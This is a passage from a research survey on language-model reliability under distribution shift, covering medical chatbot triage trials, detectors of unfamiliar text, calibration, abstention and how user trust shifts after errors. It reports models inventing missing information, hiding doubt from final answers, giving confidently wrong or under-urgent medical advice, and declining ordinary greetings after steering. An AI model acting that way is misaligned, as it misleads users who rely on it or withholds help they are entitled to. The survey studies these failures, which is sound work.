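The staged cases test reasoning from incomplete information. They are not a clear test of distribution shift, because experts wrote every stage and the cases are public, so the models may have trained on them. They are relevant to the Oxford trial because users' first messages are also incomplete. A user who reveals symptoms slowly will often get advice while the model should still be considering several conditions, which may be the stage where models are weakest.

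### Newer models and the developers' reply

The models in the Oxford trial are out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company had phased out the version tested and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions. According to OpenAI's internal data, the current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more questions addresses the right weakness, but it helps only if they are the right questions and users understand the advice that follows. Meta did not respond to the newspaper. After the staged-case study, Anthropic told The Washington Post that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits on medical questions, and that its policy requires a qualified professional to review AI-assisted diagnoses.

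Tests of newer products give mixed results. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports results for 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 replies. In 52% of the emergencies, the advice was less urgent than it should have been. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure but still recommended waiting, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. The advice also tended to be less urgent when the user, or a friend or relative in the case, played down the symptoms. The patient's race and gender usually made no difference.

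*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) questions whether such tests measure what happens in ordinary use. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, assessed 17 scenarios in both an exam-style format and a format like a patient's message. Their accuracy in judging urgency averaged 63.6% in the exam style and 70.1% in the patient style. Moving away from exam questions can therefore help a model, at least when the message contains the information it needs. However, language models drafted these messages under a doctor's direction, so the messages may include details that a worried patient would leave out.

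None of these tests involved real users, but in October 2026 Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported on a study that did. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Taking a history means asking questions, which is the task the Oxford participants needed help with. But the study had no comparison group and took place at one hospital, and Google's parent company funded it. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3%, and patients at home have no doctor watching.

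No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with models from late 2026. A registry entry copied by the website Syfrah describes a similar experiment, in which members of the public use either DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses.

### Trust in the advice

Bean and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in language models, both in general and for medical purposes, and whether they would recommend one to family or friends. They asked only after the task, so the ratings don't measure changes in trust. The published procedure also has no step in which participants learned the right answers, so someone who had followed bad advice would have had little reason to trust the chatbot less.

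Participants' comments suggest different levels of trust in the chatbot. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", while another apparently withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. Participants in the trial thus relied too much on some wrong suggestions and too little on some right ones, and an average trust rating would show neither problem. Those who ignored a correct suggestion did not necessarily distrust the chatbot, since they had to choose among right and wrong suggestions without knowing which was which.

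Outside the trial, people who use medical chatbots vary widely in how much they trust them. An April 2026 survey of about 5,600 American adults by the West Health-Gallup Center, described in a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that one in four used chatbots for health information. Tim Lash of the West Health Policy Center told the Post that about a third of respondents used AI and trusted it, a third used it without trusting it, and the rest were unsure. Among those who used chatbots for health information, 14% said they had skipped seeing a health professional because of what the AI told them. The survey did not measure whether that advice was right.

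## Detecting unfamiliar text and declining to answer

Participants in the Oxford trial had no reliable sign of which of the chatbot's suggestions were right. A system could give such a sign by recognising unfamiliar text, then warning the user, asking a question or passing the case to a person. Some detectors of unfamiliar text work very well on some kinds of shift. But models often answer unfamiliar text correctly, so even an accurate detector can be poor at predicting errors.

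### Two scores for unfamiliar text

A detector computes a score for each text and flags the text if the score crosses a threshold. Arora, Huang and He compared two scores in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. The confidence score is the classifier's own confidence, its highest probability for any label k:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x)=\max_k\,p(y=k\mid x)$$

A low score suggests that the text is unfamiliar.

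The perplexity score measures how poorly a language model trained on the same texts as the classifier predicts a new text. It doesn't use labels. High perplexity suggests that the text is unfamiliar. Some AI-text detectors use the same measure but look for low perplexity.

The confidence score has a blind spot for background shift, which follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that the background features φ_b and the semantic features φ_s are independent of each other for any given label. Then

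$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(\phi_b\mid y')\,p(\phi_s\mid y')\,p(y')}=\frac{p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(\phi_s\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Background features are equally common under every label, so p(φ_b | y) is the same number in every term and cancels. For example, "movie" might appear in 30% of both positive and negative reviews, while "beautifully" appears in 4% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones. If the two labels are equally common, a review with both words has a 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 80% chance of being positive. Replacing "movie" with a word that appears in only 0.1% of reviews of either kind makes the text 300 times less probable, which would raise its perplexity, but the confidence score stays at 80%.

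The derivation uses the true probabilities, which a trained classifier may not match. When Arora and colleagues used a larger classifier, its confidence distinguished Yelp reviews from IMDB film reviews much better. They suspect that the larger model had learned some background features.

### Fourteen pairs of datasets

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa for the confidence score and GPT-2, a language model of similar size, for the perplexity score. They trained both on one dataset, then tested whether each score could distinguish that dataset's test texts from those of another. Twelve of the 14 dataset pairs were background shifts between sources of reviews or of natural language inference examples. The other two were semantic shifts, in which the unfamiliar texts belonged to classes left out of training.

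They measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text is scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, if two familiar texts have perplexities of 20 and 40 and two unfamiliar ones have 30 and 90, the unfamiliar text has the higher perplexity in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 75%.

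| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Yelp reviews | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| Yelp reviews | Film reviews (SST-2) | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| Inference pairs (SNLI) | Inference pairs (RTE) | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| Inference pairs (RTE) | Inference pairs (SNLI) | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| Inference pairs (MNLI) | Inference pairs (RTE) | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |
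| News, five categories | News, 36 other categories | 60.2 | 78.9 | no right label available |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, ten other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | no right label available |

Perplexity was the better detector on 11 of the 12 background shifts, but confidence was better on both semantic shifts. Two semantic shifts are a small sample, but confidence also detected unfamiliar text better when the researchers moved more news categories out of the training data.

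Perplexity separated Yelp reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%). A company that left all flagged reviews unclassified would have lost thousands of correct labels to avoid a few errors.

Confidence was poor at detecting unfamiliar text on that pair, but across the 12 background shifts it was a better sign of lost accuracy than perplexity. Its AUROC was above 75 in all five shifts where accuracy fell by more than six points, and below 68 in the other seven. Perplexity showed no such division. Its AUROC was near its highest on Yelp, where accuracy rose, and at its lowest on the shift from MNLI to RTE, where accuracy fell by 8.3 points. Arora and colleagues explain that a well-calibrated classifier should be confident on unfamiliar text that it labels correctly, so its confidence there will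 resemble its confidence on familiar text.

### Text that defeats both scores

Both scores did much worse on eight challenge sets built to expose models' weaknesses. On HANS, the test of shortcuts in natural language inference, confidence had an AUROC of only 55.0. RoBERTa was about as confident on these pairs as on ordinary ones, as one would expect of a model that relies on a shortcut, because the pairs still contain the words that made it confident in training. Perplexity scored 98.3, probably because the HANS sentences come from a few templates with an easily recognised style.

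On most of the other sets, perplexity was worse than guessing. It scored 42.4 on a set that added "and true is true" to each hypothesis, because the change was so small. Another set added the phrase five times to each premise, and the score dropped to 19.6 because repeated words are easy to predict and so lower perplexity. Perplexity scored 4.5 on a set where each hypothesis copied the premise but replaced a word with its opposite. A developer could turn 4.5 into 95.5 by flagging low perplexity instead of high, but that rule would miss nearly all of HANS, and developers don't know in advance which kind of text a model will receive.

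The most natural challenge set consisted of film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. Perplexity scored 53.5 and confidence 63.7, so neither would have been much use for detecting these reviews.

### Calibration after a shift

A model's confidence is useful for detecting errors only if it falls when accuracy falls. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods of estimating confidence on image, text and advertising data. With every method, both accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates got worse as the test data became less like the training data.

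One of the methods was temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfidence. A classifier computes a raw score z_k for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a number τ first:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

In temperature scaling, a τ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence. Developers choose τ using held-out familiar text, so it may not suit unfamiliar text. Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on newsgroup posts about ten topics, then gave it posts about ten others. Temperature scaling hardly increased its uncertainty about the new topics.

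Ensembles, which average the probabilities from several separately trained copies of a model, did best overall. On images, the researchers got most of the benefit from five copies. Because training runs vary, the copies' predictions for an unfamiliar text can conflict, which makes the average less confident. Averaging would not help with a fault that all the copies share, such as BERT's failure on passive sentences in HANS.

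Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured the calibration of pretrained models on three tasks. The table gives their results for RoBERTa, with expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. The upper row in each pair is the source the model was trained on.

| Test data | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
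| Inference, SNLI (familiar) | 91.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Inference, MNLI (new) | 78.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Paraphrases, Quora (familiar) | 91.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Paraphrases, Twitter (new) | 86.7 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Sentence endings, SWAG (familiar) | 82.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Sentence endings, HellaSWAG (new) | 41.7 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |

Temperature scaling worked on all the familiar data but made little difference on HellaSWAG, a harder version of SWAG designed to exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models. The best temperature (τ) was 1.10 for SWAG and 2.77 for HellaSWAG. Label smoothing, which trains a model to give the right label a probability of 90% rather than 100%, nearly removed the miscalibration on HellaSWAG but made calibration on SWAG about five times worse. Developers therefore have to decide how cautious to make a model before they know what text users will give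 it.

Pretraining helped more than either adjustment. An older model had an ECE of 40.4 on HellaSWAG.

### Answering only some of the questions

A system that can't avoid errors can still decline questions it is likely to get wrong. In selective prediction, the system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested this with a BERT model trained on SQuAD. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which included trivia questions and questions about news articles.

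BERT's highest probability was a poor basis for deciding whether to answer. At a probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets, so with any single threshold, it answered too many unfamiliar questions.

The researchers therefore trained a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether BERT's answer is correct. The calibrator used only the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on data from SQuAD and one of the other datasets, but never the one used in the test. For comparison, they trained an outlier detector on the same information to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and had the system decline questions that seemed to come from elsewhere.

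Each method's threshold was set so that 80% of the answers it gave were right. BERT would have got about 60 of every 100 questions right if it had answered them all, so the table can show how many of those right answers each method gave and how many it withheld.

| Basis for declining | Questions answered, of 100 | Right answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 38 | 30 | 30 |
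| Highest probability | 48 | 39 | 21 |
| Trained calibrator | 56 | 45 | 15 |
| Perfect knowledge of errors | 75 | 60 | 0 |

The last row shows the best possible result. A system that ranked all its right answers above its wrong ones would give all 60 right answers and could add 15 wrong ones while keeping its accuracy at 80%. The outlier detector did worst because BERT answered roughly 40 to 50% of questions correctly on four of the five unfamiliar datasets, and declining every question from those datasets loses the correct answers too.

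Overall accuracy that meets the calibrator's 80% target can also hide a large difference between users. The system was right on 89% of the SQuAD questions it answered, but on only 60% of the unfamiliar ones. For someone who asked only unfamiliar questions, two in five of the answers they received would have been wrong.

The calibrator worked best when its extra training data resembled the test data. Trivia questions helped with SearchQA, which also uses snippets from the web, but no dataset helped much with questions that require combining several facts. Some errors may also be less serious than they look. When Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident errors from one pair of datasets, 62 were valid alternative answers or differed only slightly from the expected wording.

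### The price of a refusal

Whether withholding 15 right answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong one does. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes this explicit. A right answer earns 1 − c, a wrong answer loses c, and declining scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

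$$p(1-c)-(1-p)\,c=p-c$$

so the system should answer only when p exceeds c. At c = 0.85, a mistake costs almost six times as much as a right answer earns.

The same rule applies to the 2020 results. Compared with answering everything, the calibrator gave up 15 right answers and avoided 29 wrong ones. It does better if 29c is greater than 15(1 − c), or when c is above about 0.34. Declining was therefore worthwhile unless the benefit of a right answer was at least about twice the harm of a wrong one. However, the rule assumes that a refusal does no harm, which is more realistic for a customer who can be passed to an agent at once than for someone with no other source of advice.

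Terven and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen3-14B, an open language model. They trained a copy of the model to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, using questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. With the trained judge, the system answered 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions instead of 20.2%, and errors among its answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. They then tested the system, without further adjustment, on NQ-Open, a dataset of questions that people had typed into a search engine. The judge was meant to catch errors after a shift like this, but it became less reliable itself. The system still beat the untrained version, but it scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

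Making a model more cautious can also cause it to decline when it should answer. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers shifted models' internal activity in a direction associated with declining. On questions that were subjective, ambiguous or about recent events, the models declined at most 44% of the time before the change and at least 88% after it. On ordinary conversational openers, they declined 8–14% of the time before and 64–90% after. One altered model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context.

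### Questions that nobody could answer

A model should decline some questions even when their wording is familiar. Kamath and colleagues found that recognising these questions is a separate skill. Their calibrator scored 54.0% at picking out questions that a passage did not answer, barely above the 48.9% from always choosing the more common option.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions. Some had false premises or no known answer. Others left out essential information, such as a question that asked how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the weight needed to work out the dose. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer than smaller ones. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information, models almost never declined. This fits the Oxford trial's evidence that chatbots sometimes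 offered a diagnosis before they had the facts.

Two models trained to reason at length were worse at declining to answer, doing so 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers, and they sometimes invented the missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers during training encourages definite replies. A prompt describing when to decline helped, without causing many more unnecessary refusals. An automatic judge that agreed with people 88% of the time scored the replies, so small differences between models mean little. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

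### Stated confidence in 2026

Later results are less uniformly bad. *ConfidenceBench* scored models' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The score reflects both calibration and accuracy, and lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than this guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

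The test included questions that no model could have looked up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models tended to report 25% confidence on these questions, which signalled that they were guessing. GPT-5 also scored better with its standard or high reasoning setting than with the low one. This seems to conflict with the *AbstentionBench* result, although reporting low confidence is a different task from declining to answer.

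Other models still give little warning. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Its stated confidence was nearly always between 90 and 100%, so a user could not have used it to decide which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

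A change of language can make a model's confidence much less useful for deciding when to decline. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven open models the same exam questions in English and in 16 African languages. AUROC, which here measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages. A model that declined enough questions to keep its error rate at the English level could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibrating the models for each language brought their average confidence closer to their accuracy but did not raise that share, because it did not change how the answers ranked by confidence.

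Grimbly warns against blaming the language alone. Confidence also separated right from wrong answers poorly on the hardest English questions. When the comparison used only enough of those questions to match English accuracy to accuracy in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared. The models may be worse at judging their answers in these languages, or the questions may be harder for them there, but either way their confidence is a poor guide for a user who needs an answer in Wolof.

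### A gradual fallback

A system doesn't have to choose between a full answer and none. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, blend a model's prediction p_f with a safer fallback prediction p_0:

$$p(y\mid x)=w(x)\,p_f(y\mid x)+\bigl(1-w(x)\bigr)\,p_0(y\mid x)$$

The weight w(x) lies between 0 and 1 and can only fall as the input gets further from the training data, with distance based on the model's internal representation of the text. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 90% chance of being positive and the fallback is 50%. With a weight of 0.25, the blend is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 60%. For classifiers, the method actually blends the raw scores, but the idea is the same. The method uses held-out familiar data, some of it more unusual than the rest, to learn how fast the weight should fall, so it needs no examples of the shift.

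The researchers trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews from three other sites. TrustMix reduced the average loss from 1.72 to 1.47 on Yelp, from 1.57 to 1.35 on TripAdvisor and from 1.54 to 1.40 on Google Play. Most of the gain came from making less confident predictions, which simpler methods also do. The best of those methods had average losses of 1.47, 1.36 and 1.40 on the same three sites.

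The result also depends on the fallback, which by default is the average of the model's predictions on its training data. The prediction for a review from an unfamiliar site therefore moves towards a typical Amazon rating, even if people on that site rate things differently. The weight depends on distance, which is useful only if the model does worse on distant texts. The rank correlation between distance and loss was 0.27 on TripAdvisor and 0.09 on Yelp, where a distant review was hardly more likely than any other to get a bad prediction.

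## How users' expectations and trust change after wrong answers

Chatbots often answer questions they should decline, so users have to decide what to ask and which answers to believe. Users usually have little to base these decisions on except the answers they have already seen.

### How people generalise from one answer

Someone who sees a chatbot solve a university physics problem will probably expect it to manage simple arithmetic, but may conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this way of generalising from one answer to other questions the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected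 18,972 examples from questions in 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT during the survey to identify pairs that would change people's estimates. On new pairs its AUROC was 81%, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right, so people generalise in fairly regular ways. BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from wrong answers than from right ones. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that an estimate would change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

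These expectations affect which questions a model receives. A benchmark measures accuracy over a fixed set of questions, but in use the mix depends on what people believe the model can do. If h(x | f) is the share of questions that are x when people use model f, and t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\;t\bigl(x,f(x)\bigr)$$

Vafa and colleagues point out that this is a distribution shift that users themselves help to cause.

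A more capable model can be less accurate in use if its right answers lead users to expect too much of it. In one example, model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. The user sees that A can do only arithmetic, gives it those ten questions and gets ten right answers. After seeing B handle multivariable calculus, the user gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. B is at least as good as A on every question, but its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for A. The user gets ten more right answers from B but also ten more wrong ones, and so is worse off with B if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

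The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate how people would expect eight models to do after seeing one answer, then compared these beliefs with the models' actual answers. They scored each belief b, a probability between 0 and 1, as

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b)=y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, so a perfect score is 1.

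| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | Score at 90% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, but the differences at 99% are tiny. With α = 99, the score is close to the average doubt, 1 − b, that people would have had about the answers a model got wrong. They would have thought GPT-4's wrong answers only one or two percentage points more likely to be right than Alpaca's. The division also means that a model gets no credit for making fewer errors, so GPT-4's low score doesn't imply that a cautious user would get more wrong answers from it. Nobody in the study chose which questions to give a model.

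After Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions some football players had swapped into, people became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people overestimated how closely a chatbot's choices would resemble human choices, particularly their own. In the paper's theoretical model, improving a chatbot's choices can harm people who think it is more human than it is, because they respond by delegating the wrong decisions to it.

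### Errors on questions people find easy

If models failed only on questions that people find hard, users could avoid most errors by asking easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a safe range of difficulty in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people would expect the average person to fail.

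Models did worse on questions that people judged harder, so people's sense of difficulty was somewhat useful for predicting errors. But the models also failed on very easy questions. None of Meta's LLaMA models answered 60% of questions correctly, even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

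Zhou and colleagues explain why better models can cause more disappointment. Early models could not add 20 and 183, so people did not use them for sums. Later models could often add 50-digit numbers, which encouraged people to use them as calculators. When one of these models fails at "Add 3913 and 92", the error affects someone who was relying on the model.

The newer models gave fewer non-answers and more wrong answers that looked plausible. Many of the older models' non-answers were irrelevant text rather than sensible refusals, but nobody would have mistaken them for answers. The people who checked the models' output for the researchers often accepted wrong answers. Both the models' errors and the checkers' mistakes were rare only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. Most of the checkers were not experts, so specialists might have caught more errors.

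The 2024 study left out models that reason at length or use tools. In an accompanying document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose these examples, so the list doesn't show how common such failures are. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and models on computer code deliberately made hard to read. The correlation between human and model accuracy across tasks was 0.30 to 0.47 for four small reasoning models and near zero for models tuned for coding or for following instructions. A programmer's own sense of difficulty would therefore have been a weak guide to the reasoning models' errors and almost useless for predicting the others'.

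*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated users who hand over a document for many rounds of editing, in 52 professional fields. Even the leading models corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were few but severe, and they built up without warning. The study did not compare easy and hard edits, but its results suggest that someone who checks a few passages and finds them correct could easily be wrong about the rest.

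In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI tool's failures at easy tasks damage trust more than its failures at hard ones. Each of 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

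Even the number of errors had little effect on bids. If the tool's success rate stayed at 90%, 70% or 50%, the chance to use it would be worth an average of 45, 35 or 25 cents. That is a range of 20 cents, but bids differed by only six. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have expected to do worse than the examples they saw. That could explain why bids were low, but it less easily explains why they changed so little. On a questionnaire, expectations of AI did fall slightly more after errors on easy tasks, so a study that measured only stated trust would have reached a different conclusion.

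### A betting game with confident errors

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, followed trust over a longer series of answers. Participants saw 60 questions, one at a time, each with an answer and a confidence figure from a simulated AI system. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had won. The questions concerned invented facts, such as which painting had turned up in a hidden vault, so participants could not know or look up the answers and had to rely on the system's confidence and their experience with it.

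The system was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A control group of 39 people saw only ordinary answers like these. A second group of 30 people saw ten ordinary answers, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary answers.

The five errors had a lasting effect. Bets averaged 7 cents in the control group and 5 cents in the group that saw the errors. The control group judged 89% of answers correctly, and the other group 78%. After the errors ended, the control group gained 5.2 cents per question, and the other group 4.0 cents. When the researchers compared each person's bets before and after the errors, they estimated a drop of 1.4 cents.

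For a third group of 40 people, the researchers replaced the five confident errors with five right answers given at 10% to 40% confidence. They bet significantly less than the control group, but their trust fell less than it did after confident errors. Their earnings suffered almost as much, at 4.2 cents per question.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The drop in bets in the table comes from comparing each person with themselves, and the gain per question covers the nineteenth question onward.

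| Confident errors | People | Drop in bets (cents) | Gain per question (cents) | Average bet, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 (%) | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 5.3 | 6.6 | 92 | 6.8 | 92 |
| 1 | 27 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 87 | 6.4 | 88 |
| 3 | 39 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 84 | 5.9 | 82 |
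| 5 | 30 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 86 | 5.3 | 90 |
| 7 | 30 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 80 | 5.5 | 86 |
| 9 | 30 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 72 | 5.8 | 84 |

One confident error had no significant effect on bets (p = 0.24), but with only 27 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Bets fell most after five errors. Further errors did not lower bets any more, but they made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least for a while.

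In the table, the five-error group judged 86% to 90% of later answers correctly, well above the 78% in the main comparison. The lower figure may include the five misleading questions, which most people got wrong, but this is unclear from the paper. If the table better reflects their later performance, these people had almost regained their ability to judge the answers but were still betting less.

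We can estimate how much this caution cost the five-error group. If the size of a bet is unrelated to whether it wins, someone who bets b cents and is right with probability q gains b(2q − 1) cents on average. After question 40, the average gain was therefore about 6.8 × 0.84 ≈ 5.7 cents for the control group and 5.3 × 0.80 ≈ 4.2 cents for the five-error group. If the five-error group had bet as much as the control group but judged no better, they would have gained about 5.4 cents. Smaller bets therefore account for roughly four fifths of the difference between the groups, and poorer judgements for the rest.

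### Distrust that spreads to other topics

A distribution shift often affects only some of a user's questions, so it matters whether users limit their distrust to those. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave 62 people mixed trivia and mathematics questions and put the confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. People noticed which subject had the errors, but more than half of the drop in bets carried over to the other subject.

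*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a similar carry-over in people's stated beliefs about an assistant's accuracy. In the study, 240 people used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each task. If a person's estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher.

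Someone who has never used an assistant for travel planning has some reason to expect better travel plans from one that is good at grammar, since better models tend to be better at many things. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict when they argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. Carrying expectations over from an old task becomes a mistake when they outweigh direct evidence about the new one, or when the user knows that the assistant's fault was confined to the old task.

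### How much distrust the errors justified

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging the bets. Suppose a user starts with no idea how accurate a system is, so that every accuracy from 0 to 100% seems equally likely, and assumes that its accuracy never changes. After r right answers out of n, the user should expect the next answer to be right with probability

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}$$

For the betting game, with answers rounded to whole numbers, this gives the following.

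| Answers seen | Right answers | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First ten ordinary answers | 7 of 10 | 0.67 |
| The same, then five errors | 7 of 15 | 0.47 |
| The same, then 45 ordinary answers | 39 of 60 | 0.65 |
| Control group, 60 ordinary answers | 42 of 60 | 0.69 |

By the end, the five errors should have lowered expected accuracy from 43/62 to 40/62, a drop of about five percentage points, or 7%. But the average bet was almost 30% lower than the control group's. On this calculation, people stayed suspicious much longer than the evidence justified.

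Participants could bet that the system was right or that it was wrong, so its confidence was useful if it helped them tell which. For ordinary answers it helped a great deal, because every answer above 55% confidence was right and every answer below 45% was wrong. Someone who followed that rule, and guessed "right" in between, would have judged about 91% of answers correctly, roughly the same as the control group. The five errors broke this rule where it had seemed most reliable.

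The calculation therefore needs repeating using only answers with at least 70% confidence. About a quarter of ordinary answers were in that range, and all of them were right. A control participant would see about 16 such answers and, by the end of the game, should expect the next one to be right with probability 17/18, or 0.94. A participant in the five-error group would see about 15 right answers and five wrong ones, for a probability of 16/22, or 0.73. This gap is much larger than the five-point difference in overall accuracy, and it justifies some lasting caution.

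It still does not seem enough to explain the bets, because an answer with a 73% chance of being right is worth betting on. To lower the overall average by two cents by betting less on only a quarter of the answers, people would have had to cut those bets by about eight cents, to almost nothing.

Both calculations assume that the system's accuracy never changes, which a participant had good reason to doubt. A system that is right 70% of the time gives five wrong answers in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. A sensible user might conclude that something had broken and could break again, and bet less for a long time. Another might conclude that the fault had been fixed and return to the old bets. Either response can be consistent with Bayes' rule, depending on what the user believes about how such systems fail.

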